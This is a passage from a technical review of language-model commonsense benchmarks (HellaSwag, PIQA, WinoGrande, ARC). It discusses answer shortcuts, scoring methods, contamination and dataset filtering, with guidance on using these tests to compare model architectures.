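| Pythia 1B | 45% | 37% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59% | 44% | 70% |
| Granite 3.1 1B | 62% | 47% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62% | 47% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66% | 48% | 69% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 69% | 52% | 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 84% | 62% | 71% |
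| OLMo 2 32B | 87% | 65% | 74% |

(The middle column adds up rounded shares, so it can be off by a point.)

If the endings held no clues to the answer, accuracy without the context would be about 25%. Every model scored higher, and on average about 70% of choices stayed the same without the context. The result with "Lorem ipsum" was similar. Llama 3.2 1B picked the right ending both times on 43% of items and the same wrong ending both times on 26%. If its choices with and without the context had been unrelated, they would have matched on about 36% of items.

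Without the context, all ten models also answered the same 18% or so of the items correctly. If their successes had been independent, that figure would have been well under 0.1%, so the models must respond to shared cues in the endings.

This shows that HellaSwag endings contain a lot of information about which one is right. Models also use the context, since accuracy was 7 to 22 points higher with it than without it, and the strongest models gained the most. When a model chose the same ending both ways, the context may have pointed to the ending that already looked best.

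Some agreement is unavoidable in cloze format. Write $c$ for the context and $a$ for an ending. The log-probability that decides the answer splits into two parts:

$$\ln p(a \mid c) = \ln p(a) + \ln \frac{p(a \mid c)}{p(a)}$$

The first part is how probable the ending is on its own, which stays in the score however well the model uses the context. The second part is what the context adds, which is the PMI score from the section on scoring. Gu and colleagues found that models choosing by PMI alone got 61.2% of HellaSwag items right on average, so the contexts also carry a lot of information.

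A model's choices with and without the context can agree less often when it sees all the endings together. Chizhov and colleagues also had the two largest models read the four numbered endings and write the number of the best one. OLMo 2 32B scored 86% with the context and 50% without it, and made the same choice both times on only half the questions. Qwen 2.5 32B still scored 70% without the context, so this format doesn't stop every model from choosing well without it. The 68% average agreement that the researchers report includes these two runs.

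For architecture research, the most important result in the table is that the models rank almost the same with and without the context. Only the two weakest models swap places. When a new architecture beats its baseline by a point or two on HellaSwag, the whole gain may come from better judgement of which endings are ordinary, fluent text, and validation loss already measures something close to that. Running both models again without the contexts would take little compute and would show how much of the gain depends on using them.

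### Length and memorisation

Length is one of the cues. Llama 3.2 1B scored 13 points higher when the correct ending was the longest, even though Chizhov and colleagues used the average log-probability per token. Averaging can still favour long endings because the first few tokens of a text are the hardest to predict. Suppose the first five tokens of any ending have a log-probability of −4 nats each and later ones −2. A ten-token ending then averages −3.0 per token and a twenty-token ending −2.5, so the longer one wins even though neither is more sensible. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens left a similar correlation with length. In half the items, the lengths of the endings differ by more than 17%. Length may not explain the whole 13-point gap, because items whose correct ending is longest could also be easier in other ways.

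Models might also succeed without the context because of contamination, which means that test items were in the training data and the model remembers the answers. Chizhov and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this is the main cause. First, many of the choices that stayed the same without the context were wrong, while memorised answers would have been right. For three of the ten models, most of the unchanged choices were wrong. Second, they measured how closely each validation item resembled items in HellaSwag's own training set, and found that items where a model kept its choice were no closer to the training set than items where it changed.

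Neither check rules out a subtler kind of contamination. The correct WikiHow endings come from a public website, while GPT wrote the wrong ones for the dataset. A model trained on web pages may therefore have seen an item's correct ending even if HellaSwag wasn't in its training data. It would then give that ending a higher probability, with or without the context, and still make many mistakes on other items.

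### Asking the same thing in other ways

If a model gets an item right because it understands the situation, it should also be able to answer other questions about that situation. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HellaSwag-Pro* with 1,600 English and Chinese items, each rewritten in seven ways. The language model Qwen-Max drafted the new versions, and people checked them.

In one of the original items, a lady walks to a barbell, bends down and grabs the pole. The right ending is that she stands and lifts the weight over her head. The rewritten versions do the following:

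- reword the context and the right ending
- give the ending and ask what came before it
- ask why she lifts the weight
- ask for the correct order of the sentences
- change the story, so that she hesitates and a different ending becomes right
- ask what she will not do
- take away the grounds for every ending and add a "none of the above" option

GPT-4o scored 88.6% on the original English items and 70.2% on the rewritten versions. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which is closer in size to the models used in architecture research, fell from 56.9% to 39.6%. People scored 95.6% and 96.0%. Simple rewording had little effect on model scores, which is further evidence that models don't rely on having memorised the exact sentences. The question about what the lady will not do was the hardest, with an average accuracy of 9.01%, far below chance.

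The open models scored low partly because Li and colleagues tested them in cloze format, which can't properly handle a "none of the above" option. The negated items also have a problem with grammar. In the published example, the context ends with "The lady will not", and the right answer, "swings and lands in her arms", doesn't fit grammatically, but the wrong answer "bend her knees and lift the barbell" does. A model that chooses the most probable continuation may get this item wrong for that reason. GPT-4o's 18-point drop is stronger evidence that correct answers on HellaSwag can overstate what a model understands, because GPT-4o was given the full question.

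### What the score can still be used for

Researchers who keep using HellaSwag can reasonably reply that they need a score that rises when a model improves, which doesn't require the test to measure common sense. Chizhov and colleagues accept that the score is still a useful engineering signal, although they object to reading it as a measure of reasoning. The table of ten models supports this use, because the small models' HellaSwag scores range from 41% to 69% at sizes where many harder tests give scores near chance.

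The 2025 paper offers a cleaner test, GoldenSwag, which might give a better signal. It keeps 1,525 of the 10,042 items. Chizhov and colleagues removed items with language errors, several good endings or large differences in length, and also items that at least seven of their ten models got right without the context. The small models scored below chance on the remaining items without the context. The last filter made that result likely, because it removed items those same models had answered correctly. This filter is another form of adversarial filtering, and future models may use cues that these ten did not.

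*PerCoR* instead replaces GPT's endings with human-written continuations, so a model can no longer find the answer by spotting machine-written text. People scored 89.5% on an easier version of HellaSwag made this way and 83% on a harder one. The harder version therefore also lowers the ceiling on accuracy, probably because some borrowed endings make sense in their new context.

Cleaning the items seems to have little effect on how models rank. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran 23 models on HellaSwag and GoldenSwag and found largely the same ranking on both. GoldenSwag scores were also no better than HellaSwag scores at predicting results on eight other tasks, such as tracking a story character's false beliefs.

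Gevers and Daelemans found some evidence that scores on commonsense tests help predict performance on other tasks. They fitted a statistical model to data from five families of language models and tested it on a sixth. Model size and scores on unrelated tests explained about 4% of the variation in accuracy on TRIP, a test of which events are physically possible. Adding scores from a group of commonsense tests that included HellaSwag raised this to 45%. Gains on most other tasks were smaller or less consistent. In a separate analysis that held size, model family and scores on the unrelated tests constant, no correlation between a commonsense test and a task remained statistically significant, though 23 models are too few to detect a modest correlation.

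The models in that study ranged from 1 to 72 billion parameters, and almost any workable test will rank models that far apart in size roughly correctly. Architecture researchers compare two models of the same size, whose scores may differ by a single point. A stable ranking across the wide range doesn't show that HellaSwag and GoldenSwag would rank two such close models in the same order.

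## PIQA: choosing the workable way to do a physical task

People wrote both answers to every item in PIQA (Physical Interaction: Question Answering), whereas a language model wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings. PIQA should therefore contain fewer traces of machine-written text that a model could pick up. Models can still answer most of its items without being given the question, and it is hard to tell how much of that is a flaw in the benchmark.

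### How people wrote the items

Bisk and colleagues wanted to test knowledge that people get from handling objects and seldom write down. For example, hardly anyone writes that a toothpick is a bad tool for applying eyeshadow, so a model that learns only from text may never learn it. The researchers first let annotators think up tasks and tools freely, but the annotators kept naming ordinary kitchen or garage items, such as forks and hammers. The researchers then gave them links to projects on instructables.com, where people post instructions for making and repairing things.

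Each annotator looked at a project for inspiration and wrote two items. Each item had a goal, a solution that works and a "trick", meaning a similar solution that sounds reasonable but fails. The researchers asked for subtle tricks and ruled out obvious ones, such as cooking with motor oil. Annotators often made the trick by editing their own solution, and in about 60% of items the two solutions differ by only one or two words. Other annotators then answered the items, and the researchers dropped items with low agreement. Many of the dropped items had a correct answer but required expert knowledge, such as woodworking terms.

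The researchers also removed items with giveaway wording, using AFLite, a form of adversarial filtering that discards whole items instead of replacing the wrong answers. They fine-tuned BERT-Large on 5,000 items and used it to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers. They then trained simple classifiers on random parts of the data to predict the right solution from those numbers, and AFLite dropped the items that the classifiers predicted correctly too often. BERT-Large processed the goal together with the solution, so AFLite didn't specifically check for items that a model can answer without the goal.

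The best model at the time, RoBERTa-Large, scored 77.1% on the test items after fine-tuning. GPT scored 69.2%. BERT-Large scored lowest, at 66.8%, probably because AFLite had used it to choose the items. On the validation items, RoBERTa-Large scored 79.2% and people scored 94.9%. The human figure comes from a majority vote among annotators who had scored at least 90% on a qualifying test, so an average person would probably do worse.

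### One item in detail

One PIQA goal is to find something lost on the carpet. The two solutions are to put a solid seal or a hair net on the end of the vacuum cleaner and turn it on. The hair net is right because a vacuum cleaner picks things up by drawing in air, which passes through a net but not through a seal. An earring is too big for the holes, so it sticks to the net instead of disappearing into the bag. The item mentions none of these facts. A model could answer correctly by knowing them, or by remembering the trick from a page of household tips.

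Bisk and colleagues measured RoBERTa's accuracy on items whose solutions differed by a single word. It got 90% right when the word was "spoon", 75% for "water" and 66% for "freeze". They suggest that spoons are easier because they have fewer uses than water. On "before", "after", "top" and "bottom", RoBERTa did little better than guessing. For example, when asked how to remove a strawberry's stem, it chose the solution that pushes a straw in from the top, but the straw has to go in from the bottom.

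### How far it tests physical reasoning

Some items depend on convenience more than physics. In one, the goal is to make sure all the clocks in a house are accurate. In the solution marked wrong, one person calls out the time from a solar clock while another walks round adjusting the rest. That would work, but the solution marked correct, replacing the wind-up clocks with digital ones, is less trouble.

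PIQA also covers a wide range of tasks. *PROST* (2021), which introduces a narrower test of physical reasoning, argues that a model would have to understand thousands of human experiences to succeed on PIQA by reasoning. A higher score could therefore come from better reasoning about objects or from remembering more household advice.

If PIQA measured a distinct physical ability, its scores should predict results on other physical tasks better than results on social ones. Gevers and Daelemans tested this by grouping commonsense tests and other tasks by subject. Overall, tests correlated less strongly with tasks in their own subject than with tasks in other subjects. The group containing PIQA, HellaSwag and two tasks about physical and everyday events came closest to the expected pattern, though not consistently. Those two tasks had only about 60 and 100 items, so this is weak evidence either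 way. Gevers and Daelemans also found that their 23 models ranked in much the same order on a paraphrased PIQA as on the original, so the ranking doesn't seem to depend on the exact wording.

### Answering without the goal

Chizhov and colleagues applied BenCheck to PIQA, deleting the goals as they had deleted HellaSwag's contexts. Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 86.4% with the goal and 77.1% without it, and it made the same choice both times on 81% of the questions. It scored 71.4% when "Lorem ipsum" replaced the goal, so the result depends somewhat on how the goal is removed. Both scores without the goal are far above the 50% expected from guessing.

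Because PIQA has only two options, these figures also show how often the goal changed the result:

| Gemma 3 12B's choices | Share of items |
|---|---|
| right with and without the goal | 72.4% |
| right only with the goal | 14.0% |
| right only without the goal | 4.7% |
| wrong both times | 8.9% |

The 81% is less striking than it looks, because a model with these two accuracies would make the same choice on about 70% of items even if its successes with and without the goal were unrelated. The 77.1% matters more, and it has both a harmless explanation and a damaging one.

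The innocent explanation is that one solution is often absurd whatever the goal. There is rarely a reason to seal the end of a vacuum cleaner and switch it on, so a person who hadn't seen the goal would probably choose the hair net too. Other solutions reveal the goal. Both strawberry solutions say to keep pushing until the stem pops off, so the reader can infer what the straw is for. In these cases, a model can use physical knowledge without seeing the goal.

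In some PIQA items, neither solution is absurd when read without the goal. *How Additional Knowledge can Improve Natural Language Commonsense Question Answering?* (2019) quotes an item about soothing a burnt tongue, where the choice is between putting salt on it and putting sugar on it.

The damaging explanation is that the wording gives the answer away. Chizhov and colleagues used another language model to look for language errors, and it found them in 34% of wrong solutions but only 13% of right ones. Annotators may also have left subtler clues. Swapping one word in a natural sentence often produces a less common phrase, and a model can use that to reject a solution without any knowledge of why the action fails. The two explanations are hard to separate because a description of an absurd action is usually also improbable text.

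Three experiments could help:

- Show people the solutions without the goals. If they also score about 77%, the innocent explanation becomes much more likely. If they score close to 50%, the models must be using something that people don't notice.
- Write a second goal that makes the other solution right. For the vacuum cleaner, it could be to check the hose for leaks, since sealing the end would make a leak easier to hear. A model that goes by wording would choose the hair net both times. If nobody can think of a second goal for an item, its wrong solution probably is absurd whatever the goal.
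- Rewrite the wrong solutions in the same style as the right ones, correct the errors and test again without the goals.

### Global PIQA

*Global PIQA* (2025), a newer test covering 141 language varieties, comes close to the third experiment, although it has a different purpose. Most multilingual tests are translated from English, so they miss local foods, tools and customs. For Global PIQA, more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote new items and received co-authorship instead of pay.

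The main part has 100 items in each of 136 language varieties, with two solutions per item. Of the 146 contributing groups, 128 drafted their items entirely by hand, and native speakers wrote or checked every item. Sixteen groups started from drafts by language models, and the two that reported how many drafts they kept had discarded about 80% or more of them. The organisers asked contributors to make the two solutions as similar as possible and to avoid wrong ones that were obviously absurd. Nearly 60% of the final items involve something specific to a culture, such as a dish or a holiday. The organisers also accepted items about time, customs and general knowledge, so this part is less strictly physical than the original PIQA.

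A second part has 103 questions with four options each, translated from English into 131 language varieties so that researchers can compare languages directly. Native speakers corrected the machine translations. The organisers dropped six questions because of ambiguities. One of these was about whether sugar melts or dissolves, and at least 25 of the languages use the same verb for both.

Some commercial models averaged over 90% on both parts. The best open model, Gemma 4 31B, averaged 84.9% on the main part and 82.4% on the translated one. On the translated questions, it scored 88.1% in European languages but 60.5% in sub-Saharan African languages. No model scored above 33% in Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

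Chizhov and colleagues ran the same checks on the 100 English items from the main part:

| Gemma 3 12B | PIQA | Global PIQA, English |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the goal | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| Accuracy without the goal | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Accuracy with "Lorem ipsum" | 71.4% | 70.0% |
| Language errors in goals | 20% | 3% |
| Language errors in right solutions | 13% | 12% |
| Language errors in wrong solutions | 34% | 15% |

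In the English items, right solutions have almost as many language errors as wrong ones, and the two are nearly the same length. Gemma still got about 80% right without the goal, so language errors and length are unlikely to be the main reason a model can answer such items without it. The results are compatible with the innocent explanation, but also with subtler clues in the wording. With 100 items, the five-point drop could be due to chance, so the data don't clearly show that the goals helped at all.

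For comparing small English models, 100 items are too few. Global PIQA is more useful for multilingual models, where researchers can combine many languages.

### What PIQA can add to an architecture comparison

PIQA scores rise slowly as models grow. In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) tested six DeepMind models of different sizes, all trained on the same collection of text. The largest is Gopher.

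| Parameters | PIQA with the goal | PIQA without the goal | HellaSwag with the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 62.6% | 60.2% | 28.0% |
| 117 million | 65.5% | 62.1% | 33.5% |
| about 400 million | 70.9% | 65.9% | 44.1% |
| about 1.4 billion | 74.4% | 68.4% | 56.7% |
| about 7 billion | 77.4% | 70.0% | 69.5% |
| 280 billion | 80.5% | 73.2% | 79.1% |

PIQA's advantage is that even the smallest model scores well above chance, while on HellaSwag the same model barely beats chance. Its disadvantage is that scores fall in a narrow range. Going from about 400 million to 1.4 billion parameters adds 3.5 points on PIQA and 12.6 on HellaSwag. An architectural change usually makes less difference than that increase in size, so it will probably change the PIQA score by a point or less. Scoring choices can easily hide an effect that small. The seven-billion-parameter model scored 62.5% with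 the worst choice and 78.7% with the best, a gap almost as large as the one between the smallest and largest models in the table.

Much of the improvement also appears when the model isn't shown the goal. From 44 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the PIQA score rises by 11.8 points with the goal and by 8.2 without it. The 8.2-point gain can't come from better use of the goal, though some of it may come from better knowledge of what objects can do.

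*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such tests separate similar models. It divided the spread of scores among models trained on 25 different collections of text by the typical variation between the last few checkpoints (saved versions) of a single training run. A lower ratio means that differences between models are harder to distinguish from fluctuations during training. At one billion parameters, the ratio was 4.2 for PIQA, 6.6 for ARC-Challenge, 11.8 for HellaSwag and 21.0 for ARC-Easy.

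They also checked how often, when two 150-million-parameter models were trained on different text, the text that gave the higher test score also gave the better billion-parameter model. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Test | Using accuracy | Using bits per byte on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| HellaSwag | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.3% | 95.0% |
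| ARC-Easy | 93.0% | 93.0% |

When scored by accuracy, PIQA was about as reliable as HellaSwag. Switching to bits per byte made HellaSwag much more reliable but didn't help PIQA. These models differed in their training text, not their architecture, so the figures may not apply exactly to architecture comparisons. They still suggest that a narrow PIQA lead in an experiment with small models is weak evidence about what will happen at a larger size.

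PIQA is therefore most useful as a check that a new architecture hasn't fallen well behind on everyday practical knowledge. A drop of several points is worth investigating, especially if validation loss hasn't changed. As with HellaSwag, rerunning the test without the goals would help show whether the new model had become worse at using the goals or at judging the solutions themselves. Researchers should also report PIQA separately from the suite's average, because changes on tests with a wider range of scores, such as HellaSwag, can easily outweigh a change on PIQA.

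## WinoGrande: deciding which noun a sentence refers to

Models can answer many PIQA items without seeing the goal, because a bad solution often looks bad on its own. WinoGrande's two options are harder to judge on their own, because both are nouns from the sentence. But a model can still use shortcuts within the sentence. The score also depends heavily on how researchers treat the blank.

### From Winograd schemas to WinoGrande

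A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one word or phrase, and the difference changes which noun a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy. Replacing "large" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. Grammar allows both readings, so the reader has to know that an object must be smaller than its container.

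In 2011, Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 such problems, as an alternative to the Turing test. Experts wrote the problems and tried to avoid word associations that would give away the answer. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a bad item, in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast. A model could answer by linking racecars with speed, without working out which vehicle overtook the other.

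By 2019, language models were scoring about 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge. Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that the models were using shortcuts, which other researchers had already found in 13.5% of the problems. They built WinoGrande as a larger and harder test, in which each sentence has a blank instead of a pronoun.

Crowd workers wrote the sentences in pairs called twins. Each pair had to include a word from a randomly chosen WikiHow article, which kept the topics varied, and the twins had to share at least 70% of their words. Some pairs are about two people of the same gender and others about two objects. Three other workers checked each sentence. The researchers kept it if at least two of the three chose the right noun, they agreed that one noun was clearly more plausible, and the answer couldn't be guessed from the words near the blank. About 53,000 of 77,000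 sentences passed.

### AFLite step by step

People can spot a word association in one sentence, but not a faint pattern across thousands. To find such patterns, Sakaguchi and colleagues developed AFLite, the filter that the makers of PIQA also used. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 5,000 of the sentences, with another 1,000 for checking. Discard all 6,000.
2. Use this model to turn each of the remaining 47,000 sentences into a list of numbers.
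3. Pick 10,000 sentences at random and train a simple linear classifier to predict the right option from the numbers. Have it predict the answers to all the other sentences.
4. Do this 64 times, with a new random 10,000 each time. For each sentence, work out what share of its predictions were right.
5. Remove the 500 sentences with the highest shares, counting only those with at least 75%.
6. Return to step 3 with the sentences that are left. Stop when a round removes fewer than 500, or when fewer than 10,000 remain.

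One item that AFLite flagged is about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found them exciting. "Loved" and "exciting" are both positive, so a model can choose "balls" by matching the tone of the two words, without understanding the sentence. No single word predicts the answer, so a simpler filter based on word counts would probably miss this item.

The filter left 12,282 sentences: 9,248 for training, 1,267 for validation and 1,767 for testing. To check the result, the researchers compared the numbers RoBERTa produced for sentences whose answer was the first option with those for sentences whose answer was the second. They used KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence fell from 2.53 to 0.12 after filtering, while removing sentences at random only lowered it to 2.51. But the same RoBERTa model had guided the filter, so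 a later model could still find patterns that it missed.

### Accuracy at release, and since

People scored 94.0%, based on a majority vote of three workers. RoBERTa scored 79.1% and the older BERT 64.9%, both after fine-tuning on about 41,000 sentences, most of which AFLite had removed from the test. Both models scored at chance when fine-tuned only on the 9,248 sentences that AFLite kept, but RoBERTa reached 74.7% with about 10,000 sentences from the larger training set. The models evidently learned far more from the sentences that AFLite removed than from those it kept.

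*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that the best fine-tuned system later reached 91.2%, but argues that this score reflects little progress in common sense. It also objects that many of the filtered sentences aren't really Winograd schemas, because AFLite could remove one sentence of a pair and leave the other. Slightly more than half of the filtered sentences have no twin, though Sakaguchi and colleagues put the share at about a third. The higher figure fits the validation set better, because Elazar and colleagues could pair only 568 of its 1,267 sentences.

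### Scoring the words after the blank

Architecture researchers use WinoGrande without fine-tuning and score only the words after the blank. Write $b$ for the text before the blank, $o$ for the noun that fills it and $s_1, \dots, s_k$ for the tokens after it:

$$S(o) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln p(s_j \mid b, o, s_{<j})$$

Scoring the noun itself wouldn't work. In the item about Robert and Samuel, the word that decides the answer, "less" or "more", comes after the blank. A base model processes text from left to right, and the text before the blank is the same in both twins. The model would therefore score the same name higher both times and always get one of the two right.

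Bayes' rule explains why the later words are enough:

$$p(o \mid b, s) \propto p(o \mid b)\, p(s \mid b, o)$$

The first factor is how much the model expects each noun at the blank, which partly reflects how common the noun is. Researchers score only the second factor, which treats both nouns as equally likely until the model has read the rest of the sentence. The task then becomes predicting text, which is what a base model learns to do, and the score doesn't include the length or frequency of the nouns.

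*WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez et al., 2025) describes a weakness in this method. The method measures how natural the rest of the sentence sounds after each noun, and the model might not choose the noun that scores higher. In the Robert item, only "less" should matter, but the probabilities of "time to get ready for school" also go into the total. If those words are slightly more probable after "Samuel", they can outweigh a small preference for "Robert", the correct answer.

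### Does WinoGrande resist removing the context?

Chizhov and colleagues also ran BenCheck on WinoGrande. Gemma 3 12B scored 58.9% with the context, 49.8% without it and 49.0% with "Lorem ipsum" in its place. They conclude that WinoGrande is the only test they checked that requires the context, and they attribute this to its single-word answers.

The result is correct but is weak evidence of the items' quality. Without the sentence, the model has to choose between, say, "Robert" and "Samuel", and nobody could do better than chance. In HellaSwag and PIQA, each option describes an event or an action, so the model still has something to judge. Deleting the whole sentence also deletes any shortcut in it, so the item about the monkey would pass this check easily.

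The 58.9% is very low for a model with 12 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model of the Qwen3.5 design that scored 73.5%. The most likely reason for the gap is how the answers were scored. Chizhov and colleagues don't say how they handled the blank, but on HellaSwag they append each option to the question. Doing the same on WinoGrande would put the noun after a sentence that still has a blank in it, a format that base models seldom see in training.

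Other results support this explanation. Gemma 2 2B, an older and much smaller model from the same family, got 68% when Gevers and colleagues scored the words after the blank. Llama 3 8B lost about 15 points on WinoGrande when Gu and colleagues had it answer with a letter instead.

The 73.5% comes from the Olmo 3 suite, where Llama 3.1 8B scored over 10 points higher than in Gu and colleagues' set-up. If the suite raises a small model's score by as much, 73.5% corresponds to about 63% elsewhere, which is believable for a well-trained model of this size. Running Gemma 3 12B through the harness with default settings would show whether the low score comes from the method.

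### Looking for cues inside the sentence

Deleting part of the sentence is more informative than deleting all of it. Sakaguchi and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on only the end of each sentence, starting shortly before the blank, such as "because the ___ is too large". On the test set, BERT scored 51.9% and RoBERTa 50.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so these words alone don't reveal the answer.

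Elazar and colleagues ran two similar checks on a RoBERTa model they had fine-tuned on WinoGrande. In one, they kept only the part of the sentence with the pronoun or blank. In the other, they removed only the two nouns, which leaves "doesn't fit into because it is too large". Neither version makes sense to a person, so a score well above chance suggests that the model is using a shortcut.

They also introduced a stricter score that gives credit only when the model gets both twins right. Guessing then scores 25% instead of 50%. The table gives this score with the ordinary one in brackets:

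| What the model sees | Winograd Schema Challenge | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| whole sentence | 79.4% (89.7%) | 58.5% (71.5%) |
| sentence without the two nouns | 40.4% (60.7%) | 31.1% (53.1%) |
| only the part with the pronoun or blank | 33.9% (64.9%) | 22.3% (53.1%) |

WinoGrande has fewer shortcuts than the original challenge, probably because of AFLite, though some seem to remain. The WinoGrande figures cover only the 568 validation sentences that have a twin. The model scored 78.3% on all 1,267 validation sentences, which implies about 84% on those without a twin. Elazar and colleagues suspect that these sentences contain more artifacts.

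They also tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT without fine-tuning. They put the right noun in the blank and had the model choose between the two words that distinguish the twins, such as "large" and "small". On WinoGrande, the models chose correctly 53% to 59% of the time but got both twins right in at most 21% of pairs, below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that always chooses "large", whichever noun it sees, would show this pattern because it gets one twin right and the other wrong. Accuracy near 50% can therefore come from always choosing the same word as well as from guessing.

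Architecture researchers could report the stricter score with almost no extra work, because they already have the model's answer to every sentence. However, because there are only 284 pairs, the stricter score would distinguish two similar models less reliably than the ordinary score.

### WinoWhat: moving the blank to the end

Gevers and colleagues rewrote the validation sentences so that the blank comes last. One original sentence compares pudding from a shop 15 minutes away with ready-made frosting from a shop 5 minutes away and ends "The ___ was closer". They changed the ending to "so the closer choice was the ___". All the relevant context now comes before the blank, so the researchers could score the noun itself.

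Five language models drafted the new sentences, and the researchers chose the best draft or corrected it by hand. They also dropped 82 of the 1,267 originals for faults such as bad grammar or an answer that follows from word association. These are the scores on both versions, with the sizes in billions of parameters:

| Family | Sizes | Original | Rewritten | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
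| LLaMA 1 | 7, 13, 30, 65 | 70%, 72%, 76%, 77% | 58%, 60%, 64%, 67% | 12, 12, 12, 10 |
| Llama 2 | 7, 13, 70 | 69%, 72%, 78% | 58%, 62%, 70% | 11, 10, 8 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 68%, 74%, 66% | 59%, 68%, 56% | 9, 6, 10 |
| OPT | 1.3, 6.7, 13, 66 | 60%, 66%, 65%, 69% | 53%, 54%, 56%, 58% | 7, 12, 9, 11 |
| Pythia | 1, 2.8, 6.9, 12 | 54%, 60%, 61%, 63% | 53%, 52%, 52%, 52% | 1, 8, 9, 11 |

(The largest Gemma 2 model did worse than the smallest on both versions. Google reports 83.7% for it, so the result here may reflect a technical problem.)

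Every model did worse on the rewritten sentences. Gevers and colleagues conclude that WinoGrande overestimates how well models reason. That may be right, but they also changed the scoring and acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. The new scoring is affected by how common each noun is, which the original method leaves out. A model can now favour "frosting" over "pudding" because it is the more common word, which has nothing to do with distance. The raw sum also favours nouns with fewer tokens.

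Some of the fall could also come from the rewriting. Gevers and colleagues admit that some sentences sound unnatural. In one of the examples they gave the language models to imitate, the original is about whether a dress or a hat would be less noticeable, but the rewritten version is about which would be more noticeable, so the right answer changes. They checked the drafts by hand and would have caught many such errors. But three of them rated a sample of 100 only on whether the sentence was grammatical and whether the blank came last, so the ratings don't measure how often the answer stayed the same.

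The WinoWhat paper plans another version of its dataset, with new wording but the blank still in the middle, which would show how much of the drop in scores comes from the wording alone. WinoWhat isn't much use for small models, because OPT 1.3B and all four Pythia models score close to chance on it.

The researchers also had GPT-4o label each item with one or more kinds of common sense it requires: physical, social, numerical, spatial or temporal. Its labels agreed fairly well with those a person gave to 100 items (a kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). No kind was hardest for every model family. On the original sentences, OPT models did best on physical items and worst, or joint worst, on temporal ones, but Llama 2 7B did best on temporal items. The numerical, spatial and temporal groups are much smaller than the other two, so some of these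 differences are probably due to chance. A new architecture's gain on one of these small groups would therefore need a lot of supporting evidence.

### Contamination

Memorisation might also explain why models did worse on the new wording. Contamination of the training data ranges from a web page that describes the test to a full copy with answers. Researchers usually look for it by searching for long strings of words from the test, which misses reworded items. The answers to WinoGrande's final test set are private, so most papers report scores on the validation set, whose answers are public.

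Gevers and colleagues searched for complete validation sentences in two collections of text. They found none in the Pile, Pythia's training data, yet the larger Pythia models lost 8 to 11 points on the rewritten sentences. In RedPajama, an open reconstruction of LLaMA 1's training data, they found 22 sentences, or 1.7%, all from academic papers. LLaMA 1 models didn't do significantly better on those 22, although a test on so few sentences could easily miss a real effect. Even if the models had answered all 22 from memory, that would explain at most 1.7 of the 10 to 12 points they lost.

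RedPajama contains 58% of the original Winograd Schema Challenge, and the Pile contains about 30%. Rewriting a sample of 100 sentences from the challenge lowered scores by 18 to 32 points, far more than on WinoGrande. Memorisation probably explains part of that drop, and the shortcuts that Elazar and colleagues found may explain some of the rest. Gevers and colleagues also labelled and rewrote 100 sentences from WinoGrande's private test set, and 17 of 18 models did worse on the new versions, so memorised answers are unlikely to be the main reason for the drop on WinoGrande.

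Contamination matters less when researchers compare two architectures trained on the same data, as Wang and colleagues require, because both models have seen the same leaked items. It doesn't always cancel out, however. Suppose a share $c$ of the test has leaked. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the two models' accuracies on clean items, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ their accuracies on leaked ones. The difference between their scores is

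$$(1-c)(a_1 - a_2) + c\,(m_1 - m_2)$$

Suppose two models each get 60% of clean items right, but the first has memorised every leaked item and the second has memorised none. Although the two are equally good at the task, the first leads by 0.7 points if 1.7% of the test has leaked, and by 12 points if 30% has leaked.

Larger models tend to memorise more, so leaked test items are most likely to skew a comparison when the two architectures have different numbers of parameters. A looped transformer that matches a standard one in computation has far fewer parameters and might score a few points lower just because it memorises less. Researchers who train their own models can check for this by searching the training data for test items and reporting the scores again without them. If a paper compares its own model with a downloaded one trained on other text, different test items may have leaked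 into each, and using the same test settings doesn't correct for that.

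## ARC: answering school science questions

ARC's questions come from science exams for schoolchildren, whereas researchers built HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande to test machines. Many ARC questions depend on facts pupils have to learn, such as what a barometer measures. An ARC score therefore depends on both how much science a model has learned and how well it can apply it, and the two are hard to separate.

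### The Easy and Challenge parts

Clark and colleagues collected 7,787 multiple-choice questions without diagrams. About two thirds came from an anonymous partner of AI2, and most of the rest came from US state exams. To find the harder questions, they ran two simple methods on every question, using about 50 billion tokens of web text.

The search method looks for a sentence that states the answer. For each option, it sends the question and the option to a search engine and records the engine's score for the best match. It picks the option with the highest score.

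The co-occurrence method uses PMI, which here measures how much more often two words or short phrases appear near each other than chance would predict:

$$\text{PMI}(x,y)=\ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Suppose "mineral" appears in one of every 1,000 ten-word stretches of text and "hardness" in one of every 2,000. If the words were unrelated, they would appear together in one of every two million stretches. If they actually appear together in one of every 100,000, that is 20 times as often, and the PMI is ln 20, or about 3.0. The method pairs each phrase in the question with each phrase in the option, averages the PMI over all the pairs, and picks the option with the highest average.

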